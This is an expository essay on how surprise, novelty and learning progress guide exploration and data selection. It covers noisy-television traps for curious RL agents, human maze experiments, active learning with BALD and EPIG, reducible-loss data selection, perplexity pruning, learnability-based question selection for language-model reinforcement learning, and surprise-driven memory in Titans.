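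Mavor-Parker and colleagues built an agent that predicts both the next image and how much error noise alone is likely to cause, then subtracts that expected error from its actual error to get its reward. The agent needs a lot of data before it can estimate the noise well. In a test by Hou and colleagues with images of handwritten digits, the rewards took about 400 training steps to settle at zero, and until then the agent received different rewards for predictable and random transitions.

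Hou and colleagues' own method, Learning Progress Monitoring, returns to Schmidhuber's idea and makes it cheap. A second network learns how large the previous version of the agent's model tended to be wrong in each situation, and

reward = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

If static has always produced an error of 5 and produces 5 again, the reward is 0. If a new corridor used to produce an error of 5 and now produces 3, the reward is 2. The earlier error is an average over past models because Hou and colleagues prove that comparing with a single earlier model can give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something. On the digits, rewards for both kinds of transition reached zero after about 150 steps.

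They also compared seven methods on a simulated car in a valley. In the noisy version, one of the controls froze the car and returned random readings. The figures are the share of 100 possible combinations of position and speed that the agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| What the method rewards | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
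| Error on features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Change in situation, measured by a learned distance | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Distance from situations in memory | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Learning progress (Hou and colleagues) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus expected noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Noise reduced the performance of learning progress least, but without noise it ranked fifth of seven. Its lead with noise is also uncertain, because it beat model disagreement by 6 points and its results had a standard deviation of 14.6 points across runs. The evidence is stronger in a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit, where the learning-progress agent explored the most in both noisy versions. It reached 1,434 places when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when standing still brought up a random photograph. On *Montezuma's Revenge*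 it scored within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation.

Learning progress has another weakness, which a noisy television doesn't expose. A model's error can stay flat for a long time, or rise, while the model is still reorganising itself. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) points out that a reward based on the change in error would record no progress while the error is flat and negative progress while it rises. It proposes measuring how the model's internal settings are changing instead.

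Elmoznino and colleagues tried to avoid retraining by using sequence models that improve their predictions from the examples in their input while their parameters stay fixed. The reward then needs only extra predictions. They measured progress by how much better the model predicts everything that came later when it can see a given observation than when that observation is hidden. They tested this in *Mastermind*, the code-breaking game, and added noise by choosing one colour, different each time, and replacing it with a random colour before scoring the guess. An agent rewarded for surprisal did nearly as well as possible without the noise but worse than random guessing with it. The agents rewarded for progress still did well with the noise.

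Elmoznino and colleagues prove that the method has a limit. If each observation depends on the last as well as on the unknown rules, no reward built from a finite number of such predictions always matches the information gain. This limit applies to an agent exploring a maze, since where it can go next depends on where it is, but not to a game of *Mastermind*, where the player can make any guess at any time.

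*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) suggests that some agents can avoid getting stuck on noise without an explicit filter. An agent that learned how situations follow one another in time covered all of a 256 by 256 grid despite a noisy-television region.

### Rewards that mislead a perfect agent

All of these agents were still learning, so a bad result could come from the reward or from the training. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) separate the two in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* by working out mathematically what an agent would do if it maximised its reward perfectly.

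Their example is a machine with an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose between two modes. *Inspection* reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches the display off. *Play* keeps the display running, and the display responds to the buttons with random digits and colours, by rules the agent already knows. Inspection is better for learning, because an agent that has inspected can still listen for the alarm and could produce the display's random output itself.

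An agent rewarded for surprisal always chooses play, however patient it is. An agent with a count bonus also chooses play if it plans 64 steps ahead or more, since a blank display keeps showing the same thing. An agent rewarded for Bayesian surprise chooses inspection for any fixed planning horizon, unless it adds up rewards over an endless future without discounting them. In that case, any alarm that is going to ring eventually does, so both choices total two bits and the reward favours neither.

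A second example tests other measures of belief change. Four coins are hidden. One option reveals all four at once, and the other reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth. The expected Bayesian surprise is 4 bits for the first option and 3 bits for the second. Now suppose the reward is instead the sum of the absolute changes in probability, a rival measure that Roche and Shogenji compare with KL divergence. The agent begins with 16 equally likely arrangements, so seeing all four coins moves one probability from 1/16 to 1 and fifteen from 1/16 to 0, for a total of 1.875. Each single coin rules out half the remaining arrangements and doubles the probability of the rest, for a total of 1, so three coins earn 3. The agent therefore prefers the second option, which teaches it less in more steps. Expected Bayesian surprise avoids this because its total is the same however the evidence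 is split up, even though its values for particular observations aren't additive.

### Fifty random pictures and 57 people

The maze experiment by Xu and colleagues separated novelty from surprise, but it could not test whether people are drawn to noisy televisions, because every click had a fixed result until the researchers swapped two images. The maze had 11 images, and the novelty of an image was minus the logarithm of (visits + 1) / (clicks + 11). After 100 clicks, an image not yet reached would score 6.8 bits and a dead end visited 40 times would score 1.4. A click known to lead to a rarely visited image brought novelty without surprise.

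A model based on novelty-seeking predicted 51% of people's clicks during the first search, compared with 46% for the best model based on surprisal-seeking and 25% for chance. Surprise mattered after the swap, when an unexpected image made people revise their habits more than eight times as fast as usual. In that maze, though, nearly any form of curiosity would have led people away from the dead ends and towards the goal.

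*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping team, used a maze designed to distinguish between the rules. It had 58 images besides the goals, each with three buttons beneath it. Six images formed a path to the goal, and two were traps that sent people back to the start. At the fourth image on the path, one button led to an image drawn at random from the other 50. At each of those 50, two buttons led to another random image and one always led back to the path. To ensure everyone saw the random part, the researchers made whichever button a participant tried first at the fourth image the one that led there.

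Participants had to find a goal five times. They knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the researchers had made two of them practically unreachable, so each person kept finding the same one. The researchers analysed data from 57 people, of whom 21 had the 2-franc goal, 19 the 3-franc goal and 17 the 4-franc goal. The 2-franc group had good reason to keep looking for a better goal, whereas the 4-franc group had already found the best one.

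During the first search, the share of time people spent in the traps fell by about 14 percentage points, and the share they spent in the random part rose by about as much. In the later searches, people whose goal was worth less spent more time among the random pictures. The 2-franc group's last search took about as long as its second, so its members did not tire of the randomness. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept going back to the random part, although they already knew the way to the best prize.

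Ignorance of the maze does not explain this. When asked afterwards to draw the connections between the images, 30 of the 57 participants drew the entire path correctly. In another test, more than a quarter of participants linked one of the 50 random pictures to the fourth image on the path. Half of those had never made that jump, so they had worked out that the button could lead there.

The researchers then fitted four models to the clicks. One rewarded novelty, one surprisal and one information gain, measured as the change in the model's predictions of what each click would do. The fourth had no intrinsic reward but started with a high estimate of every button's value. They fitted each model to two-thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty model predicted best for most people and in all three groups, with information gain second. It predicted over 40% of clicks in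 the first search and over 60% in the last, against 33% by chance. It also came closest to participants' behaviour on 43 summary measures, such as time spent in the random part.

The random part keeps attracting someone who seeks novelty because its pictures stay more novel than the ordinary images. Suppose she spends half her time there. Each of the 50 random pictures then makes up 1% of what she has seen and has a novelty of 6.6 bits, while each of the eight ordinary images makes up 6.25% and has a novelty of 4 bits. The two would be equally novel only if she spent 86% of her time among the random pictures. Novelty stays at these levels however long she looks, but information gain shrinks towards zero, by the same reasoning as for the eight-picture screen.

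It takes about 225 random draws, on average, to see all 50 pictures at least once, so for a long time the random part contained pictures that a participant had never seen. Someone who believed that a better goal existed might sensibly have looked for it there, but this explanation does not apply to the 4-franc group. The researchers also excluded four people, three of them in the 4-franc group, as inattentive because they took more than three times as many clicks as the rest of their group. If these people kept clicking because the random pictures attracted them, the published result understates the effect. The researchers present their models, which have up to 27 adjustable settings, as summaries of the data that may not describe people's mental processes.

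### Why a cheap rule might persist

People who follow novelty into a random region waste effort, but the rule may still be worth using. In *Even if suboptimal, novelty drives human exploration*, a January 2025 preprint of their maze study, Modirshanechi and colleagues argued that this distraction may be a side effect of using a rule that takes less computation. Tracking novelty in the 58-image maze requires 58 counts, while tracking information gain requires a forecast for each of the 174 combinations of image and button, and a calculation of how much every click changes it. A rule can be "resource rational", meaning the best available to a learner with limited means, even if a learner with unlimited means would do better.

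The map-drawing test weakens this argument a little. Most participants had already done the work of learning a good deal about the maze, and could have used that knowledge to lose interest in the random part. But knowing where the buttons lead still takes less work than scoring every change in that knowledge. The 2021 maze experiment also supports the argument, because habit shaped people's choices there more than planning from a mental map did.

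The rule also performs well wherever randomness is rare. Seeking novelty would have taken people to the goal in the 2021 maze far sooner than random clicking. The habit can therefore persist even if it wastes some effort where randomness is common.

Seeking novelty also protects a learner against her own overconfidence. If she is too sure of her beliefs, expected information gain can steer her away from the sources that would correct them. Visit counts do not depend on her beliefs, so a learner who follows them keeps going to places she has rarely been, including those she has wrongly written off. The drawback is that she also spends some time in front of the noisy television.

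Other evidence suggests that people can follow their learning progress when it is easy to see. Hou and colleagues took their idea from a 2021 study by Alexandr Ten and colleagues, which found that people monitor their own progress as they explore. The infants studied by Poli and colleagues seemed to do something similar. But in Ten's experiment a single choice was enough to obtain information, while the maze required a long series of clicks with no sign of progress. People may fall back on counting when they cannot tell whether they are making progress.

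Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the 4-franc explorers to people who scroll through endless videos on social media when they have better things to do. The comparison is loose because a video can be enjoyable in itself, while the random pictures led nowhere. Clicks in the maze also took time but no money. Charging a few centimes per click would have shown whether people keep returning to the noise when they have to pay.

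## Training experiments that select data by how surprising it is

Engineers who train models face a problem like the maze explorer's. They often have more data than they can use, and a rule that favours surprising data may fill the training run with noise. Their experiments have an advantage over studies of people because they can test the finished model and measure what it learned. They usually compare it with a model trained on randomly chosen data, and several carefully reasoned selection rules have done no better than random choice.

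### Choosing which examples to label

Sometimes there are far more examples than people can label. A hospital might have 100,000 scans and a radiologist with time to label 300 of them. In active learning, the model chooses which 300 she labels. It has to choose before it sees the labels, so it needs a forecast of how informative each one will be, such as expected information gain.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a rule for this called BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement). A Bayesian model keeps many possible settings of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and gives each setting a probability. If we treat each setting as a separate model,

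BALD score = entropy of the combined prediction − average entropy of the individual models' predictions

This is the formula for the expected information gain from tossing the suspicious coin, with parameter settings in place of coin types. Suppose there are two equally probable settings. If both give a blurred scan a 50% probability of showing a tumour, the combined prediction and both individual predictions each have an entropy of 1 bit, so the score is 0. If one setting gives a second scan 95% and the other gives it 5%, the combined prediction is again 50%, but each individual prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the score is 0.71. The radiologist's answer on the second scan would show which setting to trust. A rule that used only the combined entropy would rank the two scans equally. Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations in which such a rule kept selecting noisy cases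 and cases on the border between two categories.

BALD's formula also saves computation because it uses only the current posterior. Measuring the drop in uncertainty directly would require a new posterior for each combination of scan and possible label, or 200,000 posteriors for the hospital.

BALD scores one label at a time. *BatchBALD* (2019) explains that retraining a large network after every label takes too long, so engineers usually pick several of the highest-scoring examples at once, which amounts to scoring the batch as the sum of its separate scores. If the hospital had ten near-copies of the disputed scan, their scores would add up to 7.1 bits, although finding out which of two settings is right can yield at most 1 bit.

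### Information about the wrong things

BALD counts every bit about the parameters equally, whether or not it improves predictions anyone needs. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) prove that a learner can gain unlimited information about the parameters while learning almost nothing about the predictions she needs. In their example, she wants to know the height of an unknown curve between 0 and 1, and the heights at distant points are unrelated. Suppose she measures the curve at 100, 200, 300 and so on up to 10,000. Each noisy measurement gives her half a bit about the curve, for a total of 50 bits, but she still knows essentially nothing about the stretch from 0 to 1. As she takes more measurements and spaces them more widely, her information about the curve grows without limit while her information about that stretch shrinks to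 zero.

Ebrahimi and colleagues found that this mismatch did less harm than the reverse, but they studied standard statistical models. In many of these, such as straight-line fits, more precise parameter estimates improve predictions everywhere. A neural network has many redundant parameters, so data can provide a lot of information about them without improving its predictions.

A large, messy pool of examples makes the problem worse because it contains more oddities for BALD to pick. In a simulation with 100,000 unlabelled points and a budget of 50 labels, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that BALD did far worse than random selection. BALD also protects only against noise in the labels, not in the inputs. Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized training on points that are learnable*, mixed images of random pixels into a set of handwritten digits until they made up a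 fifth of it. After a warm-up period, about a fifth of BALD's choices were random-pixel images, so it avoided them no better than random selection would.

Bickford Smith and colleagues' remedy is the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG:

EPIG = expected drop in the entropy of the model's prediction, averaged over the inputs it will have to predict

The researchers tested EPIG on a task where the model had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits, and the other eight were all labelled "neither". EPIG beat BALD and random selection by a wide margin, and by a smaller one when all ten digits mattered. It still led when the researchers did not tell the program which digits the test would contain and let it use the pool as a guide. On three other datasets, EPIG beat BALD in some cases and matched it in the rest. It takes more computation than BALD for this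 kind of task.

*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to a measure MacKay introduced in 1992. *When, Where, How* (2026) applies it to tabular foundation models, which are large pretrained networks that make predictions about tables of data from examples in their input. Its score is zero exactly when no possible label would change the prediction. A label with a positive score can still be useless, just as one toss of the suspicious coin changes the forecast but not the best bet.

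### Reducible loss

When the labels already exist, computing power becomes the scarce resource. In web text, for example, the next word serves as the label. Because the labels exist, the engineer can check the model's actual loss on each example before deciding whether to train on it. The simplest rule is to train on the examples with the highest loss, which at least avoids material the model has already learned.

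Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, began from the goal. They wanted the example that, if the model trained on it, would most reduce the loss on a holdout set, which is data set aside from the same source as the final test. Training on every candidate to find out would cost far too much, but Bayes' rule provides a way round. For a model that has already learned from some data,

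P(holdout labels | this example) ÷ P(holdout labels) = P(this label | holdout set) ÷ P(this label)

The left side is how much the example would help with the holdout set, and the right side is how much the holdout set would help with the example. Taking logarithms gives

drop in holdout loss from this example = current loss on the example − loss on it after learning from the holdout set

The last term is the irreducible loss, and the difference is the reducible loss. The engineer can estimate the irreducible loss once, before the main training run, by training a model on the holdout set. The rule is called RHO-LOSS, short for reducible holdout loss selection. Here are three invented examples.

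| Example | Current loss | Irreducible loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Noisy | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| Learnable | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

A loss of 5.0 means the model gave the example's label a probability of 0.7%. Training on the holdout set barely helps with the noisy example, which probably has a wrong label, but it raises the probability of the learnable example's label from 5% to 61%. Choosing the highest loss selects the noisy example, choosing the lowest irreducible loss to avoid noise selects the redundant one, and choosing the highest reducible loss selects the learnable one. For an ideal Bayesian learner, training on the learnable example would multiply the probability of the holdout labels by about 12, compared with 1.1 for the noisy example and 1.05 for the redundant one.

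Real networks are not ideal Bayesian learners, so the method takes three shortcuts: it uses one ordinary network instead of a distribution over many, keeps the irreducible losses fixed during training, and estimates them with a small model. Mindermann and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with those from a version that used five fully trained networks and needed much more computation. The correlation was about 0.75 after the first shortcut, 0.63 after the second and 0.51 after the third. The score is therefore only a rough approximation of the quantity in the derivation.

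### Speed-ups and their price

At each training step, the program draws a random batch of candidates, scores them and trains on the best of them, by default the top tenth. Mindermann and colleagues used seven datasets, five of images and two of sentences. The table shows how many epochs, or passes through the data, a model needed to reach a given accuracy on six of these datasets.

| Dataset | Target accuracy | Highest loss | Random | Reducible loss |
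|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing-1M (web photos of clothes) | 69% | never | 30 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos, 10 classes) | 80% | 81 | 79 | 39 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photos, 100 classes) | 40% | 138 | 65 | 48 |
| CINIC-10 (small photos, 10 classes) | 70% | never | 38 | 27 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of sentences) | 90% | never | 6 | 3 |
| CoLA (grammatical or not) | 75% | 8 | 34 | 3 |

The gain was largest on Clothing-1M, whose labels came from the web and are often wrong. Averaged over several network designs, selecting data by reducible loss took 18 times fewer training steps than random selection and reached a higher final accuracy (72% against 70%).

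These figures exclude the computation used to select examples. The program scores ten examples for every one the model trains on, and scoring an example takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so selection takes over three times as much computation as training. Mindermann and colleagues count training steps because engineers with spare machines can do the scoring in parallel. When they counted all the computation on Clothing-1M, including the model that estimates irreducible losses, the advantage over random selection was 2.7 times.

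The holdout model took little compute. On Clothing-1M it trained on a tenth of the data and reached only 62% accuracy, and the same model was used for all 40 training runs across five network designs. Engineers with no data to spare can split the training set in two and train a small model on each half to score the other.

A more serious limitation is that reducible loss works as a filter for novelty only on topics that the holdout set covers. If the holdout set has no Finnish text, a page of Finnish might have a current loss of 6 and an irreducible loss of 6, the same as a page of random letters, although a model could learn Finnish from enough such pages. Mindermann and colleagues regard the low score for unusual examples as an advantage, because such examples are unlikely to appear in the test. In an experiment where 20 of 100 image classes supplied 80% of the data, their method chose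 slightly fewer images from the rare classes than random selection did. They also warn that the method could neglect data about minority groups.

*Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (Sujit, Nath and colleagues, 2022) adapted the rule for agents that store their experiences and train on them again later. The standard method replays the experiences with the largest errors, including noisy ones. Sujit and colleagues had no fixed holdout set, so they subtracted the error of a slightly out-of-date copy of the agent's network from the current network's error. Their method beat the standard one across four collections of games and control tasks.

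However, the subtraction gives a different quantity from the one in the derivation. If an experience is learnable but neither copy has learned it yet, both have a large error on it, so it scores near zero, as noise does. The score is high only when the agent has become worse at an experience than its older copy is. This is learning progress with the sign reversed, so the benefit may come mainly from rehearsing what the agent has begun to forget.

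### Level with random selection on BERT

Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, tested reducible loss and highest-loss selection on BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They suspected that earlier comparisons had been unfair to random selection. Training normally updates a model in large steps that shrink over time, and the model performs best only once the steps are small. Comparing a half-finished random-selection run with a finished run of another method therefore makes the other method look faster than it is. To avoid this, Kaddour and colleagues gave each method a fixed budget of 6, 12 or 24 hours on the same reference machine and shrank the steps over that time.

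Neither selection rule beat random selection. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, random selection scored 77.1 after 6 hours, compared with 75.7 for reducible loss and 75.3 for highest loss. After 24 hours the scores were 78.3, 77.8 and 77.9, and these differences are within the variation between runs. The comparison favored reducible loss, because its time budget excluded the six hours the researchers spent training its holdout model.

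They then stopped counting the computation used for selection, so every method took the same number of training steps. Selecting by reducible loss now gave a slightly lower loss on unseen text than random selection (2.19 against 2.21) but a lower GLUE score (77.2 against 77.8). The computation spent on scoring therefore cannot be the whole reason for the failure.

One possible reason is that a passage of text mixes words that any model can guess, words worth learning and words that nobody could predict, whereas a web photo of a coat labeled "dress" is entirely noise. When reducible loss is averaged over 128 tokens, it may differ too little between passages for selection to help.

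### The middle of the web

Engineers can also select text once, before training starts. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) took 7.6 billion tokens of web text that had already passed through standard filters for repetition and offensive content. They used an existing language model to compute the perplexity of each passage. They then kept the passages with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity, in amounts from 10% to 70% of the total, and trained a new model from scratch on each selection. They judged the new models by their perplexity on unseen web text.

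Training on text from the middle of the perplexity range usually gave the best results. A small model trained on the middle 50% had a perplexity 0.97% lower than one trained on everything, and the middle 30% gave an improvement of 0.80%. Training on the lowest-perplexity text, which is the easiest to predict, gave the worst results. Two more elaborate scores, one based on early training errors and one on how much of a passage a model had memorised, did about as well as random pruning.

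An improvement of 0.97% in perplexity is only 0.014 bits per token. Pruning also saved no computing in these runs, because every small model trained on 33 billion tokens, so the one with 30% of the text went through it more than 14 times. On six GLUE tasks, the model trained on the middle 50% beat the model trained on unpruned text on four, each time by less than a point. With a larger model, even random pruning did better than no pruning. Marion and colleagues have good evidence that half of this web text was unnecessary, and weaker evidence that moderate perplexity makes text valuable.

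The best range also varies from study to study. Marion and colleagues cite two teams that used Wikipedia as the standard for natural language and removed high-perplexity text as unnatural. They also cite Sorscher and colleagues, who found that the hardest images were best when data were abundant and the easiest when data were scarce.

Some of this variation is expected, because "the middle" is a position in a ranking that depends on which text is ranked and which model scores it. If standard filters have already removed pages of random characters, the highest-perplexity text that remains will be less noisy. Marion and colleagues found that the choice of scoring model mattered more than the choice to prune. Scores from a model with 52 billion parameters gave results 2.2% better than scores from one with 124 million.

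### Single tokens

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, selected individual tokens instead of passages. They first watched what happens to the loss on each token in ordinary training. They gave a small language model 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and checked it after every billion on about 320,000 tokens of other text. The tokens fell into four groups:

- For 51%, the loss was low throughout, so the model had already learned them.
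- For 26%, the loss dropped noticeably during training.
- For 12%, the loss rose.
- For 11%, the loss stayed high, probably because nothing could have predicted them.

Lin and colleagues then trained a reference model on half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematics. They scored each token by subtracting the reference model's loss from the loss of the model being trained, which has the same form as reducible loss. The model being trained still reads the whole text, but only the highest-scoring tokens count towards its training. These are the top 60% of tokens for a small model and the top 70% for a larger one.

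The gains were much bigger than those from pruning passages. Averaged over nine sets of mathematics questions, the small model's accuracy rose from 21.6% with ordinary training to 38.1%, and a 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 55.8% to 66.2%.

Learnability may explain only part of the improvement. The reference model was trained on curated mathematics, some of it written by GPT models, so a high score marks tokens that such material helps to predict. Selecting these tokens steers the model towards the kind of mathematics in the tests, while the comparison models trained on web pages alone. When Lin and colleagues used no high-quality reference data, the average improvement was at most 3.3%. The rule also selects for learnability only loosely. If 26% of the tokens were being learned and the small model kept 60% of all tokens, more than half of those it kept came from the other three groups.

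*ssToken* (2025) reviews this line of work and describes the improvements from reference models as substantial, but calls for more practical and flexible methods.

### Tasks solved half the time

Language models also train by reinforcement learning. The model tries a mathematics question several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the correct attempts more likely. In the usual methods, how much training changes the likelihood of each attempt depends on its "advantage", which is its score minus the average score for that question. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

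*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) selects questions by "learnability", the variance of the model's marks on a question. If the model solves a question with probability p, this variance is p(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. The paper proves, under some simplifying assumptions, that the improvement from one training step has an upper limit proportional to learnability. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also favours questions with a success rate of 0.5, based on the average size of the advantages.

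Foster and colleagues had small models attempt each candidate question eight times, then trained them on the questions with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. They usually started with four times as many candidates as they needed. Across five combinations of training method and question set, the models matched the best result of random selection in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps, and their final accuracy was 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points higher.

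The speed-up was smallest, at 1.5 times, with GRPO, a popular method that divides each advantage by the spread of the marks. Foster and colleagues show that this division removes the link between p(1 − p) and the expected size of the training step. GRPO still gets no signal from questions whose attempts are all correct or all wrong, so selection can help by removing them.

The same researchers report several failures. The rule barely improved accuracy in a model that had already had a great deal of reinforcement learning, even though many questions still had high scores. When they kept a fixed store of high-scoring questions and refreshed it only occasionally, the model overfit severely, doing much better on those questions than on new ones. They also cite a 2024 study by Havrilla and colleagues, which found that two related methods brought no improvement over ordinary training.

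One limitation they list is a simple version of the noisy television problem. If someone asks a model whether a coin he has just tossed landed heads or tails, it will be right half the time however long it trains, so the question gets the highest possible score even though the model learns nothing from it. The score also ignores whether a question resembles anything in the final test.

### Rarely solved tasks

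Other teams prefer harder questions. According to Foster and colleagues, the developers of Kimi k1.5 sampled questions in proportion to 1 − p, which favours those the model fails most often. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 − p for questions the model has solved at least once and 0 for the rest. With eight attempts, the three rules compare as follows.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | p(1 − p) | 1 − p (Kimi k1.5) | Faro and colleagues |
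|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The p(1 − p) column peaks at four correct attempts, the Kimi column at none and the last column at one. This is partly because Faro and colleagues rescale the advantages so that every question with mixed results produces a push of the same total size. Half-solved questions then no longer produce a larger push than others, and rarely solved ones have more room for improvement.

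Faro and colleagues also argue that even good selection from a fixed set of questions eventually stops working, because the model masters all the useful ones. Their method generates new puzzles during training by altering the settings of those that currently score well. It outperformed the alternatives on five kinds of reasoning task with three families of models. On a dice task it reached 71.8, while the comparison method reached 33.3. The experiments combined the score with an endless supply of new puzzles, so they do not show that the score's peak is better at one in eight than at one half.

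Scores from a handful of attempts also miss tasks that are nearly within reach. A model that solves a question 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts two times in three, so the question will look impossible. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that samples many attempts from the model to find questions at the edge of its ability, then provides guidance from a teacher on a few of them. Once the model succeeds occasionally, ordinary reinforcement learning can take over. This method raised the chance of solving a question at least once in 256 attempts more consistently than reinforcement learning alone did.

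Attempts at questions take a lot of compute. To avoid wasting them, *Goldilocks RL* (2026) trains a predictor that estimates, before the model has tried a question, how much its marks on that question will vary. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) calls choosing questions at random the default in many reinforcement-learning systems for language models.

### Is the hump caused by a crude score?

Perplexity pruning and the p(1 − p) rule both favour moderate difficulty, which gives the same shape as the Wundt curve. For perplexity, a simple explanation is that the measure combines what a model could learn from a text with noise it could not. In the table of three invented examples, as current loss rises from 0.1 to 3.0 to 5.0, reducible loss rises from 0.05 to 2.5 and then falls to 0.1. On this account, the best data are those that are most surprising after we subtract the noise, rather than those with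 moderate surprise.

The best test of this explanation is an experiment in which Mindermann and colleagues deliberately added label noise. With the original CIFAR-10 labels, a network trained on the highest-loss images finished at 90% accuracy, compared with 87% for random selection. When the researchers changed 10% of the labels at random, accuracy fell to 28% with highest-loss selection but only to 85% with random selection. Selection by reducible loss gave 91% in both cases. The images and selection rules were the same, so the noise must have made the highest-loss examples a bad choice.

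Label noise is probably not the only reason that selecting the highest-loss examples can do worse than selecting at random. With the original labels on CIFAR-100, highest-loss selection reached 42% against 54% for random selection, and on CINIC-10 it reached 36% against 80%. Some of the selected images may be ambiguous or untypical, as Mindermann and colleagues suggest, and others may have been too hard for a network at the start of training. The finding by Sorscher and colleagues also suggests a cause other than noise. The best examples to train on changed from hard to easy when data were scarce, although a small dataset need not be noisier than a large one.

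These studies also don't show that the benefit rises steadily with reducible loss. Mindermann and colleagues trained on the highest-scoring candidates, by default the top tenth, and Lin and colleagues on the top 60% or 70% of tokens. Both selected from the top of the ranking down, so neither tested the middle of the range by itself. Repeating the experiment by Marion and colleagues with reducible loss as the score, and training separate models on the bottom, middle and top, would test this directly. The BERT results give reason to expect that the rise would not be perfectly steady, because training on the examples with the highest reducible loss did no better on the language tests than training on random ones, even when the computation needed to choose them was not counted.

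This explanation fails in reinforcement learning. A question that the model never solves isn't necessarily noisy, and the experiment with teacher guidance shows that some of these questions become learnable after a little help. A perfect measure of what the model could eventually learn would rank many of them at the top, yet the model would gain nothing by attempting them alone. The hump arises because a model that learns by trial and error needs both successes and failures to compare.

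The same gap between what a model can learn eventually and what it can learn now affects reducible loss. For the ideal Bayesian learner in the derivation, the score equals the gain from the example. But a real network learns in many small steps, so a page of advanced algebra can have a high reducible loss for a network that cannot yet add and would learn little from the page now. If the score instead measured the gain from the next step, the claim that benefit rises steadily with the score would be true by definition. The claim is worth testing only for scores that an engineer can compute before training on the example.

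## Memory systems that store only what surprises them

A robot or an assistant that runs for months usually can't recover an observation it didn't store, whereas a program that selects training data can usually go back for an example it skipped. *Worth Remembering* (Gorlo, Wise and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot recording at fixed intervals for hours collects thousands of clips, most with nothing new in them, and may still miss a brief event that falls between two recordings. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) also warns that one bad write can pollute an agent's memory for many steps, because the agent acts on what it has stored and then stores the results.

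Many recent designs write to memory mainly when something surprises the system, an idea their designers often take from theories of human memory. The designs differ in how they measure surprise, and few of the experiments test whether storing based on surprise works better than storing at random.

### Titans: writing in proportion to error

A standard language model compares each token with every earlier token in its window, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, add a second memory, a small neural network whose weights keep changing while the model reads. The model turns each token into a key and a value, and the memory learns to return the value when given the key. Its loss is the squared difference between its answer and the true value. The "surprise" of a token is the gradient of this loss, which gives the direction and size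 of the change that would reduce the error fastest. In the simplest version,

new memory = old memory − θ × gradient

where θ sets how strongly the token writes. Suppose the memory is a table with one number per key, and a token arrives whose value is 10 where the table has 0. The gradient is −20, so with θ at 0.1 the entry moves to 2. If the same token comes again, the gradient is −16 and the entry moves to 3.6. Each repetition writes less than the one before.

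Behrouz and colleagues worried that after a few surprising tokens the gradient can become tiny, so the memory misses what follows. They therefore carry part of each change forward, a technique called momentum, and add a decay that erases old content:

change = η × previous change − θ × gradient

new memory = (1 − α) × old memory + change

Trained layers compute new values of θ, η and α for each token. If η stays at 0.5 and there is no decay, the first change of 2 in the example leads to a further change of 1 at the next token, then 0.5, and so on towards a total of 4. If α stays at 0.1, the memory loses a tenth of its content with each token, so less than a tenth of an entry remains after 22 tokens.

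Behrouz and colleagues describe momentum as a way to memorise tokens that come soon after a surprising one. In the table example, however, momentum carries forward the surprising token's own change, so that token is stored more firmly, while an unsurprising token with a different key gains nothing. The effect is harder to predict in a neural network because it mixes its entries together.

Titans measures surprise with an error signal rather than a KL divergence, because its memory holds no probabilities over hypotheses. Like other prediction errors, this signal stays high for random values, unless the trained layers have learned to lower θ for them. Titans has no threshold, so every token that causes any error changes the memory.

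*A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) uses a score closer to belief change. Its system keeps exact copies of the tokens that most changed the model's compressed memory. It measures that change as the error multiplied by how strongly the model wrote the token in. Ranking tokens by this product worked better than ranking them by error or write strength alone.

### What the Titans results test

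Behrouz and colleagues trained models of up to 760 million parameters. At that size, the memory module without attention had a perplexity of 20.0 on Wikipedia text, compared with 21.2 for the best other model without attention and 25.2 for a standard transformer. The module's advantage was much larger when the models had to find one fact in 16,000 tokens of distracting text. In the hardest version of this test, it found the fact 81% of the time, while three other designs never did.

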